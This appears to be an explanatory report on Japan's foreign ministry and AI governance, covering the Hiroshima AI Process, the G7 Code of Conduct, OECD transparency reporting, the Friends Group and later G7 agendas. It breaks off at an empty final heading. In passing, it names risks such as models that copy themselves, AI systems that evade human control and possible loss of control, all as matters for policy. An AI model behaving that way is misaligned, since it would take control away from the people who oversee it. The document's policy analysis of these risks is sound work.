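# Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs on AI: the Hiroshima AI Process and autonomous weapons

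## What part does Japan's foreign ministry play in AI policy?

Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (MOFA) works on artificial intelligence in two areas. The first is the Hiroshima AI Process, which the Group of Seven (G7) industrial democracies began in May 2023, under Japan's presidency, to agree on international rules for advanced AI. It led to voluntary Guiding Principles and a voluntary Code of Conduct for AI developers, which Japan has since promoted well beyond the G7. The second is a negotiation in Geneva over lethal autonomous weapons systems (LAWS), which, once activated, can identify, select and attack targets without further human intervention. Those talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts particular kinds of arms.

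MOFA handles rules for both chatbot developers and weapons because Japan has to negotiate them with other governments, but different offices do the work. The Cabinet Secretariat's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs*, an official outline of the bureaus, lists arms control under the Disarmament, Non-proliferation and Science Department, and cooperation with international economic organisations under the Economic Affairs Bureau. Both units still appear on the organisation chart in the Cabinet Secretariat's *Ministry of Foreign Affairs* (2025).

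In November 2025 MOFA began choosing an AI officer for each of Japan's 156 embassies and 11 delegations to international organisations, according to Asia News Network's *'AI officials' to be assigned to Japan's embassies* (2025). Each officer is to work on both civilian and military AI, gathering information on the host country's AI activity, helping Japanese AI companies expand there, and joining international discussions on humanitarian rules for military AI.

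### Who does what in Tokyo

MOFA shares responsibility for Japan's international AI policy with other ministries and does not make domestic AI policy. The Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications (MIC) handles digital policy and represents Japan on AI at meetings of the G7's digital ministers. The Ministry of Economy, Trade and Industry (METI) is trying to build an AI industry. Since February 2024, its GENIAC programme has helped developers of foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind generative AI, obtain computing power and find partners with useful data. In *日本のAI産業競争力確保とAIセーフティ* ("Securing Japan's AI competitiveness, and AI safety"), Tsuruoka (2025) writes that METI is doing this because Japan missed the internet boom and ran a deficit of 6.7 trillion yen in digital services in 2024, which could widen if its AI also comes from abroad.

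The Cabinet Office coordinates AI policy through an office that presses the other ministries to review their own AI work, and by March 2026 the government also had a minister of state for AI strategy. The Ministry of Defense sets policy for the armed forces' use of AI. MOFA often leads when these bodies meet another government together. At the first Japan-France dialogue on AI, in Paris in June 2026, MOFA's senior deputy minister, Takeshi Akahori, led a Japanese side that included the Cabinet Office, MIC, METI, and the education and defence ministries (MOFA, *1st Japan-France High-Level Dialogue on AI*, 2026).

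Official records indicate that MIC runs the Hiroshima AI Process, although people commonly say MOFA does. In their communiqué of 20 May 2023, the G7 leaders assigned the work to "relevant ministers", acting through a G7 working group; MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital and Tech Ministers' Meeting* (2023) reprints the passage. These were the digital ministers. MIC hosted their meeting in September 2023 and co-hosted the decisive one in December with METI and the Digital Agency. An MIC official, Yoichi Iida, chaired the working group that negotiated the texts, according to Informa's conference biography, *Yoichi Iida*. By July 2025, Iida was special policy adviser to the MIC minister and chair of the Friends Group, the governments that have endorsed the spirit of the process, according to the title slide of Teramura and Iida's *Hiroshima AI Process and Reporting Framework* (2025).

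MOFA gave closing remarks at both of the Friends Group's meetings in Tokyo. MIC's *Results of the Friends Group Meeting* records that MOFA's parliamentary vice-minister gave them in February 2025. MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting of the Hiroshima AI Process* (2026) reports that MOFA did so again in March 2026, while an MIC vice-minister announced the group's action plan and an MIC office handled enquiries. MOFA's press release that day, *Parliamentary Vice-Minister for Foreign Affairs SHIMADA's attendance at the closing ceremony* (2026), mentions no larger role for the ministry.

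MOFA does not run the working-level negotiation or the Friends Group. It has a larger role at the leaders' summits and in the bilateral agreements that extend the process to particular countries. MOFA is partly responsible for the confusion about who runs the process, because its web page *AI Diplomacy* recounts the whole history without mentioning MIC.

### From Takamatsu to Tokyo

Japan had been proposing AI principles to its partners for seven years before the Hiroshima AI Process. In April 2016, at a meeting of G7 information and communications technology ministers in Takamatsu, then MIC minister Sanae Takaichi proposed eight principles for AI development, including human control of AI networks and respect for dignity and privacy. The Japan Times (2016) reported general support for further discussion, which is less than support for the principles themselves. *Towards AI Network Society*,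 an MIC presentation (Tsuchiya, 2018), describes the proposal as a "non-regulatory and non-binding international framework". In July 2017, an MIC expert group turned it into draft guidelines with nine principles. The starting points included sharing the guidelines as "non-binding soft law" and avoiding an excessive burden on developers. As prime minister, Takaichi sent the opening message to the Friends Group in March 2026.

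In 2019 Japan chaired the G20, the wider group of large economies that includes China, India and Brazil. G20 ministers agreed the group's AI principles in Tsukuba on 8 and 9 June, though writers often credit them to the Osaka summit three weeks later. MIC, MOFA and METI held the Tsukuba meeting jointly, and MIC's *Result of the G20 Ibaraki-Tsukuba Ministerial Meeting on Trade and Digital Economy* (2019) calls the principles the G20's first on AI. They drew on principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich market economies, had adopted the month before. The ministers also endorsed "Data Free Flow with Trust", a Japanese idea that data should move freely across borders while governments build confidence in how others will treat it. In Osaka the leaders of the G20 (2019) welcomed the Tsukuba statement.

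In November 2022, MIC and METI hosted the annual summit of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence (GPAI), which brings governments and experts together to work on responsible AI. Twenty-four member countries and the EU took part in the ministers' session, and Japan became chair for a year, according to MIC's *Results of GPAI Summit 2022* (2022). The summit closed on 22 November, eight days before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

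Japan entered its G7 year with the GPAI chair, drafts and contacts going back to 2016, and an official, Iida, who had been present throughout. Iida had chaired the G7 working group in 2016 and the G20's digital task force in 2019, and had headed the OECD's digital policy committee since then. These advantages probably explain the speed of what followed better than anything that happened at the Hiroshima summit.

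### The negotiation of 2023

The G7's digital ministers met in Takasaki on 29 and 30 April 2023, about six weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. They stressed that countries' different AI rules should work together. The G7 leaders discussed AI in Hiroshima on 19 May, during a working lunch of about 80 minutes that also covered the world economy and trade. The Cabinet Office's *Ｇ７広島サミット* (2023) ("G7 Hiroshima Summit") records that they told their ministers to discuss generative AI quickly and report within the year. The next day's communiqué suggested governance, copyright, transparency, disinformation and responsible use as topics.

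On 7 September the ministers held a one-hour video conference. They agreed on the outline of a code of conduct for developers, which they considered urgent, and left principles for everyone else until the end of the year.

Consultation followed at the Internet Governance Forum, a United Nations conference where governments, companies, engineers and civil society meet on equal terms. It was held in Kyoto from 8 to 12 October, and more than 6,000 people attended in person. Prime Minister Fumio Kishida told a special session on AI that the process would include views from outside the G7, and called for a balance "between promotion and regulation" (Prime Minister's Office of Japan, *Internet Governance Forum 2023*, 2023). It is hard to tell how much the session changed the finished texts, which came out three weeks later. MIC's *Results of the Internet Governance Forum Kyoto 2023* (2023) reports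 that the panellists, some from outside the G7, expressed support and expectations, and mentions no objections.

In a statement on 30 October, the leaders of the G7 (2023) welcomed a set of Guiding Principles and a Code of Conduct for organisations developing advanced AI. They called on developers to commit to the code and told ministers to complete a broader framework by the end of the year. Both texts became public two days before Britain opened its AI Safety Summit.

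The ministers finished on 1 December, again by video, with MIC's minister, Junji Suzuki, in the chair for the AI discussion. Their Comprehensive Policy Framework has four parts, which MIC's *Results of the G7 Digital Technology Ministers' Meeting* (2023) lists:

- an OECD report on the risks and opportunities of generative AI
- the Guiding Principles, now with a version for everyone who builds, deploys or uses AI
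- the Code of Conduct, still for developers only
- joint projects, for example on technology against disinformation

The ministers also adopted a work plan for the following years. The leaders endorsed the package at a video conference on 6 December.

Later accounts often confuse these dates. MOFA's *AI Diplomacy* page attributes the framework to the leaders' statement of December and doesn't mention October. MOFA's yearbook, *Diplomatic Bluebook 2024* (2024), correctly gives the ministers' agreement on 1 December and the leaders' endorsement five days later. It describes the G7's achievement less accurately, saying that the framework comprehensively set out, for the first time globally, the rules that those involved in AI are to follow. The OECD had adopted AI principles in 2019, and UNESCO, the UN's cultural and scientific agency, had adopted a recommendation on AI ethics in 2021. The new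 part in 2023 was a detailed list of actions for the companies building the most advanced systems, which no company is legally required to follow.

### Why the rules are voluntary

The code is voluntary partly because the G7 cannot legislate. Its members could have promised to write the code into national law, but they did not. In 2023 the EU was finishing its AI Act, a binding law with fines, while the United States had nothing comparable. Both could accept a voluntary text without changing course. According to an article by the Government of Japan, the drafters kept the wording somewhat abstract so that parties with different views could agree on it. In the same article, Yutaka Matsuo, the University of Tokyo professor who chaired the government's AI Strategy Council, argues that speed mattered most because the technology was moving so fast. He places Japan in the "middle ground" between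 countries that promote AI and those that lean towards regulation.

Matsuo's description is accurate about Japan's diplomacy but too generous about its domestic position, which leans towards promoting AI. The government wants far more AI in use than the country has now, and the Cabinet Office's *ＡＩ政策の現状* (2026) ("The current state of AI policy") explains why. The working-age population outside Tokyo has shrunk by about a fifth in thirty years, or some 15 million people. Over the same period, real wages rose about 3%, compared with roughly 50% in the United States. Officials who hope that AI will make up for missing workers are reluctant to adopt rules that might slow it down.

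Japanese officials prefer a method they call "agile governance". Government, companies and other affected groups agree on goals, companies choose how to reach them, and everyone repeatedly checks the results and revises both the goals and the means. The alternative is to write detailed requirements into law and wait for the legislature to update them. The 2017 draft guidelines already called for constant review and flexible revision, and the G7 leaders promised in October 2023 to update the Hiroshima texts as necessary. Agile governance is easiest to justify when nobody yet knows which requirements will work. Its weakness is that it depends on companies reporting honestly and acting on what they find, with no regulator able to compel them.

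Japan governs AI at home in the same way. In April 2024 MIC and METI issued the AI Guidelines for Business, a single set of non-binding guidance for companies that develop, supply or use AI. In May 2025 the Diet, Japan's parliament, passed a law usually called the AI Promotion Act. Its full name, given in MIC's *2025 White Paper on Information and Communications in Japan* (2025), reflects its purpose of promoting the research, development and use of AI-related technology.

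Most of the Act's duties fall on the government. Kiuchi (2025), the Cabinet Office minister then responsible, outlines the design in the presentation *日本の最新の科学技術政策* ("Japan's latest science and technology policy"): a central body to steer policy, a national basic plan, state guidelines in line with the Hiroshima AI Process, and powers to investigate problems and then offer guidance and advice. Companies are to cooperate, but the Act sets no penalty for those that do not. Other laws, such as those on personal data and copyright, still apply to them. Japan helped write voluntary rules for the G7, and the Act now uses those rules as the model for domestic guidelines that are also voluntary.

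The government has since moved further towards promoting AI. Jiji Press' *Japan to Launch AI-Linked Reform Promotion Council* (2026) reported that in July 2026 the government decided to set up a council to "drastically overhaul" the legal frameworks for AI. In the accompanying guidelines, it stressed the urgency of reorganising work around AI as the population falls.

### Safety and sales

MOFA's diplomacy has taken on the same two purposes. *AI Diplomacy* describes the ministry's aim as "safe, secure, and trustworthy AI" together with "the global expansion of Japan's AI business". *日ASEAN・AI共創イニシアティブ* (2025) ("Japan-ASEAN AI Co-Creation Initiative"), a plan for Southeast Asia by MOFA, MIC and METI, states both purposes more directly. It cites the Hiroshima AI Process as proof of Japan's leadership on safety, and its goals include new markets for Japanese companies and a share of the region's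 growth for Japan's economy. In March 2026, MOFA's Economic Affairs Bureau proposed using summit meetings, embassies and development aid to support the same effort, in *我が国が優位性を持つ技術力、イノベーション力の外交的な後押し* (2026) ("Diplomatic support for technology and innovation in which Japan has an advantage").

The two aims are partly compatible. Japanese companies cannot outspend American or Chinese ones, so a reputation for trustworthiness is one of their few advantages, and having international rules named after Hiroshima helps to build it. MOFA therefore has a commercial reason to want many countries to endorse the rules, but much less reason to want them to become stricter, since Japanese developers would have to meet them too.

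## What does the Hiroshima AI Process ask of AI developers, and do they do it?

The Code of Conduct contains eleven actions for developers of advanced AI, from testing for dangerous capabilities to labelling AI-generated content. By the end of November 2026, 44 organisations, including OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, had published reports through the OECD on how they apply it. Most describe testing, security controls and risk policies of the kind the G7 wants. But the OECD does not check whether the reports are true, so they cannot alone establish that the organisations do what they describe.

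### The eleven actions

The Code is part of the Comprehensive Policy Framework of December 2023, which has four parts that the G7 digital ministers (2023) described as complementary. The OECD report on generative AI gave the negotiators a shared list of concerns, which Teramura and Iida summarise as lack of transparency, disinformation, intellectual property, privacy, fairness, security and safety. The Guiding Principles set general rules to address these concerns, and the Code describes what a company should do to follow those rules. In the main joint project, the Global Challenge, the OECD, UNESCO and others look for and test ways to counter disinformation.

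The actions in the G7's *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* can be grouped by purpose:

- Finding and reducing risk (actions 1 and 2): developers should test their systems before and after release, using independent outsiders as well as their own staff, and fix what they find. They should also watch for misuse, and could offer rewards to people who report flaws.
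- Disclosure (actions 3, 4 and 5): they should publish a report on every significant new release, covering test results, limitations and unsuitable uses. They should also publish their risk policies, and tell other developers, governments and researchers about dangerous capabilities.
- Security (action 6): they should protect model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from hackers and from their own staff.
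- Provenance of content (action 7): where it is technically feasible, they should use watermarks or similar methods so that people can recognise AI-generated content.
- Research and standards (actions 8, 9 and 10): they should invest in safety research, apply AI to problems such as climate change and health, and help to develop international technical standards.
- Data (action 11): they should manage the quality of training data and protect personal data and intellectual property, including copyright.

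Action 1, the most detailed, lists seven kinds of risk that developers should consider when testing: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons; offensive hacking; dangers to health and safety, including those from control of physical systems; models that copy themselves or train other models; harm to individuals and communities, such as discrimination; threats to democratic values and human rights; and chain reactions that could affect an entire city or field of activity.

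The G7's Code says that systems should not pose "unreasonable risks", but it does not define the term or set a test result at which a developer must stop. Many of the actions also carry a qualifier such as "as appropriate" or "where feasible". The preamble comes closest to a prohibition. It says that organisations should not develop or deploy systems that undermine democratic values, facilitate terrorism or pose substantial risks to safety and human rights, but each developer decides for itself whether a system does so.

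### How the principles differ from the Code

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for Organizations Developing Advanced AI System* has the same eleven headings as the Code but gives less detail under each. On testing, for example, the Code adds the seven risks, secure test environments, checks at several stages and written records. On security, it adds a programme to detect insider threats.

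The Code is less strict about training data than the principles are. Under Principle 11, developers should support "appropriate transparency of training datasets". In the Code, transparency is only one of several measures they "could" take. The Code does mention copyright, while Principle 11 refers only to intellectual property in general.

The G7's *Hiroshima Process International Guiding Principles for All AI Actors* applies the eleven principles to other organisations and users as far as each is relevant, and adds a twelfth on improving digital literacy and sharing information about new risks. The Code is for developers only, so a hospital that uses a chatbot has principles to follow but no list of actions written for it.

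### How reporting works

The G7 promised in the Code to develop ways to monitor whether organisations follow it. In March 2024, under Italy's presidency, it gave the job to the OECD, which drafted a questionnaire with help from companies, academics and civil society groups. Twenty organisations from 10 countries tested the draft that summer, according to the G7's *Overview of the OECD pilot of the Hiroshima artificial intelligence process* (2024). They included large technology companies, start-ups, research institutions and firms that audit AI. The G7 agreed on the final version in December, and the OECD opened the reporting framework on 7 February 2025.

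To take part, an organisation must be based in an OECD country, a GPAI member or another country that has signed up to the OECD's AI principles. It answers 39 questions in seven sections and confirms that its answers are accurate to the best of its knowledge. OECD staff then check that the organisation is eligible, has answered every question and has provided working links. They publish the report in full but do not assess its substance, according to the rules in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*.

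Organisations that commit to the Code and complete a report can appear with their logos on the OECD's website under the "HAIP Brand". The OECD warns that this is neither an endorsement nor a certificate of compliance. It can remove an organisation that gives inaccurate information, acts inconsistently with its report or goes more than a year without reporting. But a journalist, competitor or former employee would probably have to expose a false answer before the OECD could act on it.

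The OECD published the first 19 reports in April 2025. The total had risen to only 25 by 4 May 2026, according to *Hiroshima AI Process*, a web page by the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), an American advocacy group.

The OECD (2026) launched version 2.0 on 28 May 2026, after a pilot with organisations from seven countries. It aimed to attract more organisations, especially smaller ones. The new questionnaire is simpler and more structured, and takes account of newer technology such as AI agents. It also separates model developers, application developers and deployers (organisations that put AI systems into use), so that each can focus on the questions relevant to its role. The OECD still does not verify the answers.

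Participation increased. At the end of November 2026, the OECD's public list contained 60 reports, 25 from 2025 and 35 published in October and November 2026. Sixteen of the 35 came from organisations that had reported before and 19 from new ones, ten of them French. France held the G7 presidency that year, which probably helped with recruitment.

More than 50 organisations pledged in May to use the new version, but only about 20 of them had published a report with it by the end of November. Amazon, SoftBank and the French developer Mistral AI were among those that had not. Nine of the first 25 organisations had gone more than a year without a second report. Meta, xAI and the Chinese developers have never reported.

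### One action, from the Code to the answers

Action 1, on identifying and reducing risk, mostly became the first section of the original questionnaire. The eight questions there, in the OECD's *Reporting framework for the Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct*, ask an organisation:

- how it defines and classifies risks, "such as unreasonable risks"
- how it identifies and evaluates them
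- how it tests whether a system is ready to leave development
- whether it uses incident reports (yes or no)
- what measurements it uses, and whether outsiders can report problems and earn rewards for doing so
- whether it uses independent experts
- whether it uses or helps to develop technical standards
- how it works with others to reduce risks

The G7 had not defined "unreasonable risks", and the OECD asked each company to supply its own definition. None of the seven risks in the Code has its own question, so a company could answer all eight questions without mentioning biological weapons or models that copy themselves.

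OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025) covers the most serious risks. The company says it tracks its models' capabilities in several risk categories. It requires sufficient safeguards before it releases a model that scores "High" and before it further develops one that scores "Critical". It also uses red-teaming, in which people deliberately try to make a system misbehave. More than 100 outside testers, who together spoke 45 languages, examined GPT-4o before launch. OpenAI also names outside organisations that tested its models, including the American and British AI safety institutes.

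Some of OpenAI's other answers contain much less. On incident reports, it answers only "yes", which is all the question required. On measurements, it lists what it counts, such as how often its systems flag an output, but gives no figures. On independent experts, it refers to its earlier description of red-teaming. Overall, the answers explain a good deal about OpenAI's procedures but not how well they work.

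The Japanese technology company NEC answered the same questionnaire that week in its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025). In a separate article on its general approach to AI governance, NEC writes that it checks for risks at each phase of a project, starting with planning and the proposal to the customer. One department leads the preparation of internal systems and staff training, under company-wide principles that include fairness, privacy and transparency.

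The two approaches are hard to compare because OpenAI scores a model on what it can do, whoever uses it, while NEC checks individual projects. Each approach suits the company's business, since OpenAI releases general-purpose models to the public and NEC builds systems for customers. But it means that their answers to the same question about "risk" can both be sound and still have little in common.

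### What the reports show

The OECD published its own study, *How are AI developers managing risks?*, in September 2025, covering the 20 reports available by then. (The OECD's website now says that it analysed 25, but five of those arrived after the study came out.) The OECD's summary of the findings, *G7 AI transparency reporting*, describes wide use of red-teaming and several layers of safeguards. Developers of the most capable models set thresholds that trigger extra protection, although the Code does not require such thresholds.

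Practice was weaker on disclosure and provenance. Companies with consumer products tended to publish documents about their models, but those selling to other businesses mostly disclosed information in contracts, which falls short of the public reports that Action 3 calls for. Most organisations told users when they were dealing with AI, but few used watermarks or similar tools, and larger firms were still testing them.

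Several participants also told the OECD that filling in the questionnaire had clarified roles and improved communication between their technical, legal and executive teams. This is some of the best evidence that the process changes anything inside companies, though it comes from the companies themselves.

The most thorough outside study is *The HAIP Reporting Framework* (Bogen, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), a report from the Brookings Institution, an American think tank. It draws on 24 reports, 110 survey responses from people working on AI, and interviews with developers, deployers, civil society groups and people who helped design the framework. Among survey respondents who gave an affiliation, researchers were the largest group, so the survey is a poor guide to what companies think.

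They found that the reports were too varied to compare easily. Thirteen organisations described practices across the whole company, ten also gave details of particular models, and one focused on models. Eight wrote mainly as developers and six as deployers, and the rest took a mixed or different approach. The reports ranged from 9 to 60 pages, and their length did not correspond to the developer's importance. According to the appendix by Bogen and colleagues, Microsoft's was the longest and Anthropic's had 10 pages.

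Most answers were also general and hard to verify. Companies rarely gave figures such as error rates, and most did not clearly separate current practices from plans. Some of the largest developers had the staff to answer fully but relied heavily on links to documents they had already published. Telecommunications and IT services firms described careful corporate oversight but said little about the risks of the most advanced models. Bogen and colleagues partly blame the questionnaire, because many questions asked whether an organisation did something without asking for details.

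It is also hard to know which practices the Code caused. Hersey (2025), in *A hint of an AI ‘Brussels effect’?*, reports that companies emphasised EU legislation as an influence on how they govern AI. Large developers also had commercial and legal reasons to test their models regardless of the Code.

Filing a Hiroshima report also isn't a reliable sign of how open a company is overall. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) scores developers on what they disclose about their main models. IBM came first with 95 points out of 100, yet it has never filed a Hiroshima report. xAI, which hasn't filed one either, tied for last with 14. Companies in general disclosed least about training data, computing power and what happens after release. The Code is looser than the principles on training data.

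### Compared with American and European rules

The Code borrows from the voluntary commitments that leading American developers made at the White House in July 2023. When the Code came out, Inflection AI, one of those developers, described it in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct* as building on the commitments and extending them beyond the United States. The two texts have much in common, including red-teaming, protection of model weights, watermarking and concern about models that copy themselves.

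The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is also voluntary to sign. But it gives companies a way to show that they comply with the AI Act, which binds them whether they sign or not.

| | US commitments (2023) | Hiroshima Code (2023) | EU code of practice (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal force | Voluntary promises by named companies | Voluntary, and open to any developer | Voluntary to sign, but linked to binding duties in the AI Act |
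| Specificity | Eight short commitments | Eleven actions and a list of risks, with no thresholds | Detailed measures; developers of the riskiest models must define acceptable levels of risk |
| Verification | No common reporting system | Public questionnaire, which the OECD checks only for completeness | The EU's AI Office can demand information and evaluate models, and the Commission can impose fines |

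On verification, the Hiroshima Code is closer to the American commitments than to the European code. It improves on the American commitments by having companies answer the same questions in the same place. Of the three, only the European code is backed by a regulator. Companies that had signed the European code scored above average in the *Transparency Index*. This doesn't prove that the code made them more open, since companies that were already open may have been more willing to sign.

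### Is a voluntary code enough?

CAIDP welcomed the first reports in June 2025 but argued that voluntary commitments do not give the legal clarity needed to protect human rights, and urged the G7 to turn the principles into enforceable law. The AI researcher Sara Hooker told MLex, a news service on regulation, that she doubted how far anyone could act on voluntary commitments in the long term, though she saw value in giving developers some standard questions.

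The framework's defenders, too, mainly argue that it makes disclosures comparable. The *HAIP Handbook* (2026), a University of Tokyo guide for companies, recommends the framework partly because anyone can read and compare the reports on one international platform. So far the reports are hard to compare, but Version 2.0 may help because organisations with the same role will answer more similar questions.

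However, the companies have limited what comparison can achieve by strongly opposing any ranking of the reports. They told the OECD that ranking would penalise honesty and discourage others from taking part. They have a point, because a company that admits a weakness could score below one that hides it. But if readers can't tell good practice from bad, a careful developer gains little by reporting. Bogen and colleagues add that companies may resist closer comparison because it would expose gaps in their practices.

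A stronger defence of the process is that companies under different legal systems take part. Companies in Japan, the United States, the EU, Canada, India and South Korea have answered the same questionnaire, though their governments would struggle to agree on one binding law. Habuka and Socol de la Osa, in *Enhancements and next steps for the G7 Hiroshima AI Process*, call the framework a promising sign of international alignment on responsible AI.

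The G7 also presented the Code as a first step, for developers to follow "while governments develop more enduring and/or detailed governance and regulatory approaches". There is little sign yet that it has become a basis for binding law. The EU was already developing its AI Act before the Code, and Japan's guidelines are also voluntary.

Governments could give the reports more weight without passing a law. Bogen and colleagues suggest that governments count a good report in a company's favour when they buy AI systems or award funding. They also want companies to say which parts of their reports an independent auditor has reviewed, who did the review and what it found. The first proposal makes the second more important, because companies have more reason to exaggerate when a report can help them win contracts.

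## How has Japan carried the process beyond the G7?

Japan has mainly asked other governments to endorse the Hiroshima texts by joining the Friends Group, which had 69 countries and the EU as members by August 2026. Members take on no obligations, which helps explain the group's growth and how little most of them have done. Japan has also kept the process on the agenda of later G7 presidencies and included it in a growing number of bilateral talks.

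### The Friends Group

Prime Minister Fumio Kishida launched the group in Paris on 2 May 2024, at the OECD's annual ministerial meeting, which Japan chaired that year. In a speech there, he said governments must confront "the dark side of AI, such as the risk of disinformation", according to GZERO Media's *Japan confronts the "dark side" of AI*. Nordot (2024) reported a pledge to take the lead in forming global rules on generative AI with like-minded countries. At the same meeting, the OECD revised its 2019 AI principles to take account of generative AI. Under the new version, for example, people should be able to override, repair or safely retire a system that risks causing undue harm.

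A country joins the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group by supporting the "spirit" of the process. Kishida said members would work with Japan to implement the Guiding Principles and the Code of Conduct, according to Digital Watch's *The Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group kicks off*. But the group is voluntary, and governments have no equivalent of the questionnaire that companies fill in.

MIC's *News & Updates* gives the dates the first newcomers joined, and MIC's *Latest Update on the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group and Partners' Community* (2025) lists every member as of October 2025. The August 2026 total comes from Akinai's *G7デジタル相会合、フロンティアAIの安全で議長声明* ("G7 digital ministers: chair's statement on frontier AI safety") (2026).

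| Date | Countries and regions | New members |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | 49 | Founding members |
| February 2025 | 55 | Kenya, Brunei, Nigeria, Israel, Cambodia, Viet Nam |
| October 2025 | 58 | Malaysia, Indonesia, Egypt |
| March 2026 | 66 | Eight, including Peru and Switzerland |
| August 2026 | 70 | Four more |

The group still consists mostly of rich countries. Of the 57 countries on the October 2025 list, 42 belonged to the OECD or the EU. Of the nine that had joined since the launch, only Israel belonged to either. Japan has recruited best in Southeast Asia, where only Myanmar, the Philippines and Timor-Leste had not joined by then. The African members were Egypt, Kenya and Nigeria. Arab News Japan noted that the United Arab Emirates was the only Arab member at the start, and Egypt later became the second.

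China, Russia, Saudi Arabia and South Africa were not on the list. China is the most important absence because it has the strongest AI developers outside the United States. Masaaki Taira, Japan's digital minister until October 2025, argued in a June 2026 speech that international AI governance must include China, because rules for the West alone would leave other countries to advance without limits. Boston Global Forum's *From Hiroshima to the AI Age* (2026) reports the speech, in which Taira named the Hiroshima AI Process as one of Japan's contributions. Adding more like-minded countries to the group can't achieve what Taira wants.

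Brazil came to the March 2026 meeting in Tokyo as an observer. That week MOFA was hosting AI officials from Brazil, the Philippines and five Southeast Asian members of the Friends Group on a study visit called the "AI×Trust Program". The ministry seems to help recruit members for the group, though it may not run it.

### Partners and the Action Plan

The Partners' Community is the equivalent for companies, international organisations and civil society groups. Japan launched it in February 2025 with 16 members, and it had 52 by October 2026. They include OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Anthropic, as well as CAIDP, which wants the Code replaced by enforceable law. According to MIC, the partners are supposed to help governments apply the Hiroshima texts and bring more organisations into the OECD's reporting framework. Partners don't have to report themselves, though, and IBM, which is on CAIDP's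 list of partners, has never filed a report.

At the March 2026 meeting the members adopted a one-year plan of voluntary activities, the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group's *Action Plan 2026* (2026). The section on governance calls for workshops on the OECD principles and the reporting framework, seminars, and studies of how the Hiroshima texts fit with other AI rules. The section on using AI calls for shared case studies and training, including an AI Academy in Japan that the World Bank and MIC are to run for Friends Group members.

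Of the 20 entries in the plan's annex, the only ones from governments are those from Singapore and Thailand and one from Japan's aid agency. Many of the others describe what a company was already doing. Autodesk, an American maker of design software, lists the more than 40 AI "transparency cards" it has published, and Anthropic lists its existing safety policy and model documentation. Terakawa's *Understanding the Hiroshima AI Process* describes the plan as a shift from setting principles to putting them into practice, which is hard to accept as a general description given these entries.

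A few projects are more substantial. Singapore's media and technology regulator is working with MIC to compare the Code with the AI guide of ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian countries. The comparison should show companies that follow the ASEAN guide how much more they would have to do to follow the Code. Thailand's foreign ministry planned a second workshop with the OECD, Britain and MOFA, where Southeast Asian officials would test an OECD toolkit for writing AI policy. Egypt agreed to help lead the seminars.

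### Is the group only a list of names?

When Kishida launched the group, David Boling, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, told GZERO Media that Japan would "nudge countries, not judge countries". He expected little more than "statements of high-level principles with limited value".

Attendance supports the prediction. About 40 countries and regions sent senior officials to the first meeting in February 2025, when the group had 55 members, according to NICT's *Closing Keynote Speech at the Hiroshima AI Process Friends Group Meeting* (2025). A year later the group had 66 members, but only 34 took part, according to MIC's *Outcome of the Second In-Person Meeting*. Nine of the 34, including Japan, sent someone of ministerial rank. The only governments besides Japan that the plan names as project leaders are Singapore, Thailand and Egypt. None of the projects commits a government to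 write the Code into law or, when buying AI, to favour companies that report.

The best argument for endorsement is that it helps countries that have no AI institutions yet. The World Economic Forum (2025) calls the process a flexible way for such countries to align with shared principles before they regulate. This argument is plausible in Southeast Asia, where Japan, Singapore and the OECD are offering practical help. It is much less relevant to Germany or Australia, which have their own AI policies.

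On this evidence, perhaps half a dozen governments work together through the Friends Group, and most of the rest are members in name only. The Action Plan runs until March 2027, so the comparison with the ASEAN guide and the AI Academy could still change that assessment.

### What later G7 presidencies did with it

Italy, which chaired the G7 in 2024, added the reporting framework, which let people see which companies claimed to follow the Code. Canada, which chaired in 2025, focused more on getting companies and governments to use AI. At Kananaskis in June, the leaders issued a statement on "AI for Prosperity" and a roadmap for adoption, in which the Hiroshima AI Process served mainly to build the trust needed for adoption.

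CAIDP had asked the G7's leaders for clear prohibitions and a duty to shut down AI systems that evade human control. In December 2025, under Canada's presidency, the G7's ministers in Montréal kept the reporting framework without making the rules stricter. They also asked the OECD to make the published reports easier to understand.

Safety returned to the agenda under France's G7 presidency in 2026. In their declaration of 29 May, the digital ministers welcomed the revision of the reporting framework, the Action Plan and the growth of the Friends Group among developing countries. According to the Prime Minister's Office of Japan, the title of the leaders' working lunch at Évian in June still referred to AI adoption, but described it as safe as well as fast.

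On 20 October 2026 the digital ministers met online to discuss the security of frontier AI, the most capable models. According to Akinai's summary, the statement France issued as chair describes risks from the models themselves, through cybersecurity problems and unintended behaviour that could lead to a loss of control, and from people who use them for cyberattacks or to develop chemical, biological or radiological weapons. The ministers discussed measures developers could take at every stage, including before release, and the statement calls for a coordinated approach to sharing information about risks and incidents.

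According to the statement, the ministers used the Hiroshima AI Process and the May declaration as the basis for exploring closer cooperation. The statement also lists the reporting framework among the existing work they could draw on. Building on existing work suits Japan, because a new institution would have reopened the question of who designs and leads it. But a chair's statement has less weight than a declaration that all the ministers adopt, and the measures it mentions remain voluntary. Some Japanese politicians want far more, and the Communist Party's Diet members had asked the government to press other countries to pause or ban the development of frontier AI.

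The ministers also considered a high-level group to coordinate the G7's separate work on digital policy, cybersecurity, finance and foreign affairs, but did not decide to create one. Such a group could give MOFA a more direct role than it has had so far, because one of the four existing channels, the Ise-Shima Cyber Group, is part of the foreign ministers' track.

MIC's minister, Hisayuki Fujii, told the meeting that the Hiroshima AI Process must respond quickly to new risks, and offered to use the Friends Group to spread the G7's values. Japan has had less success recruiting organisations at home. Seven Japanese organisations filed reports in the first round of April 2025, and seven had filed under the new version by early October 2026.

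### Summits, the UN and a treaty

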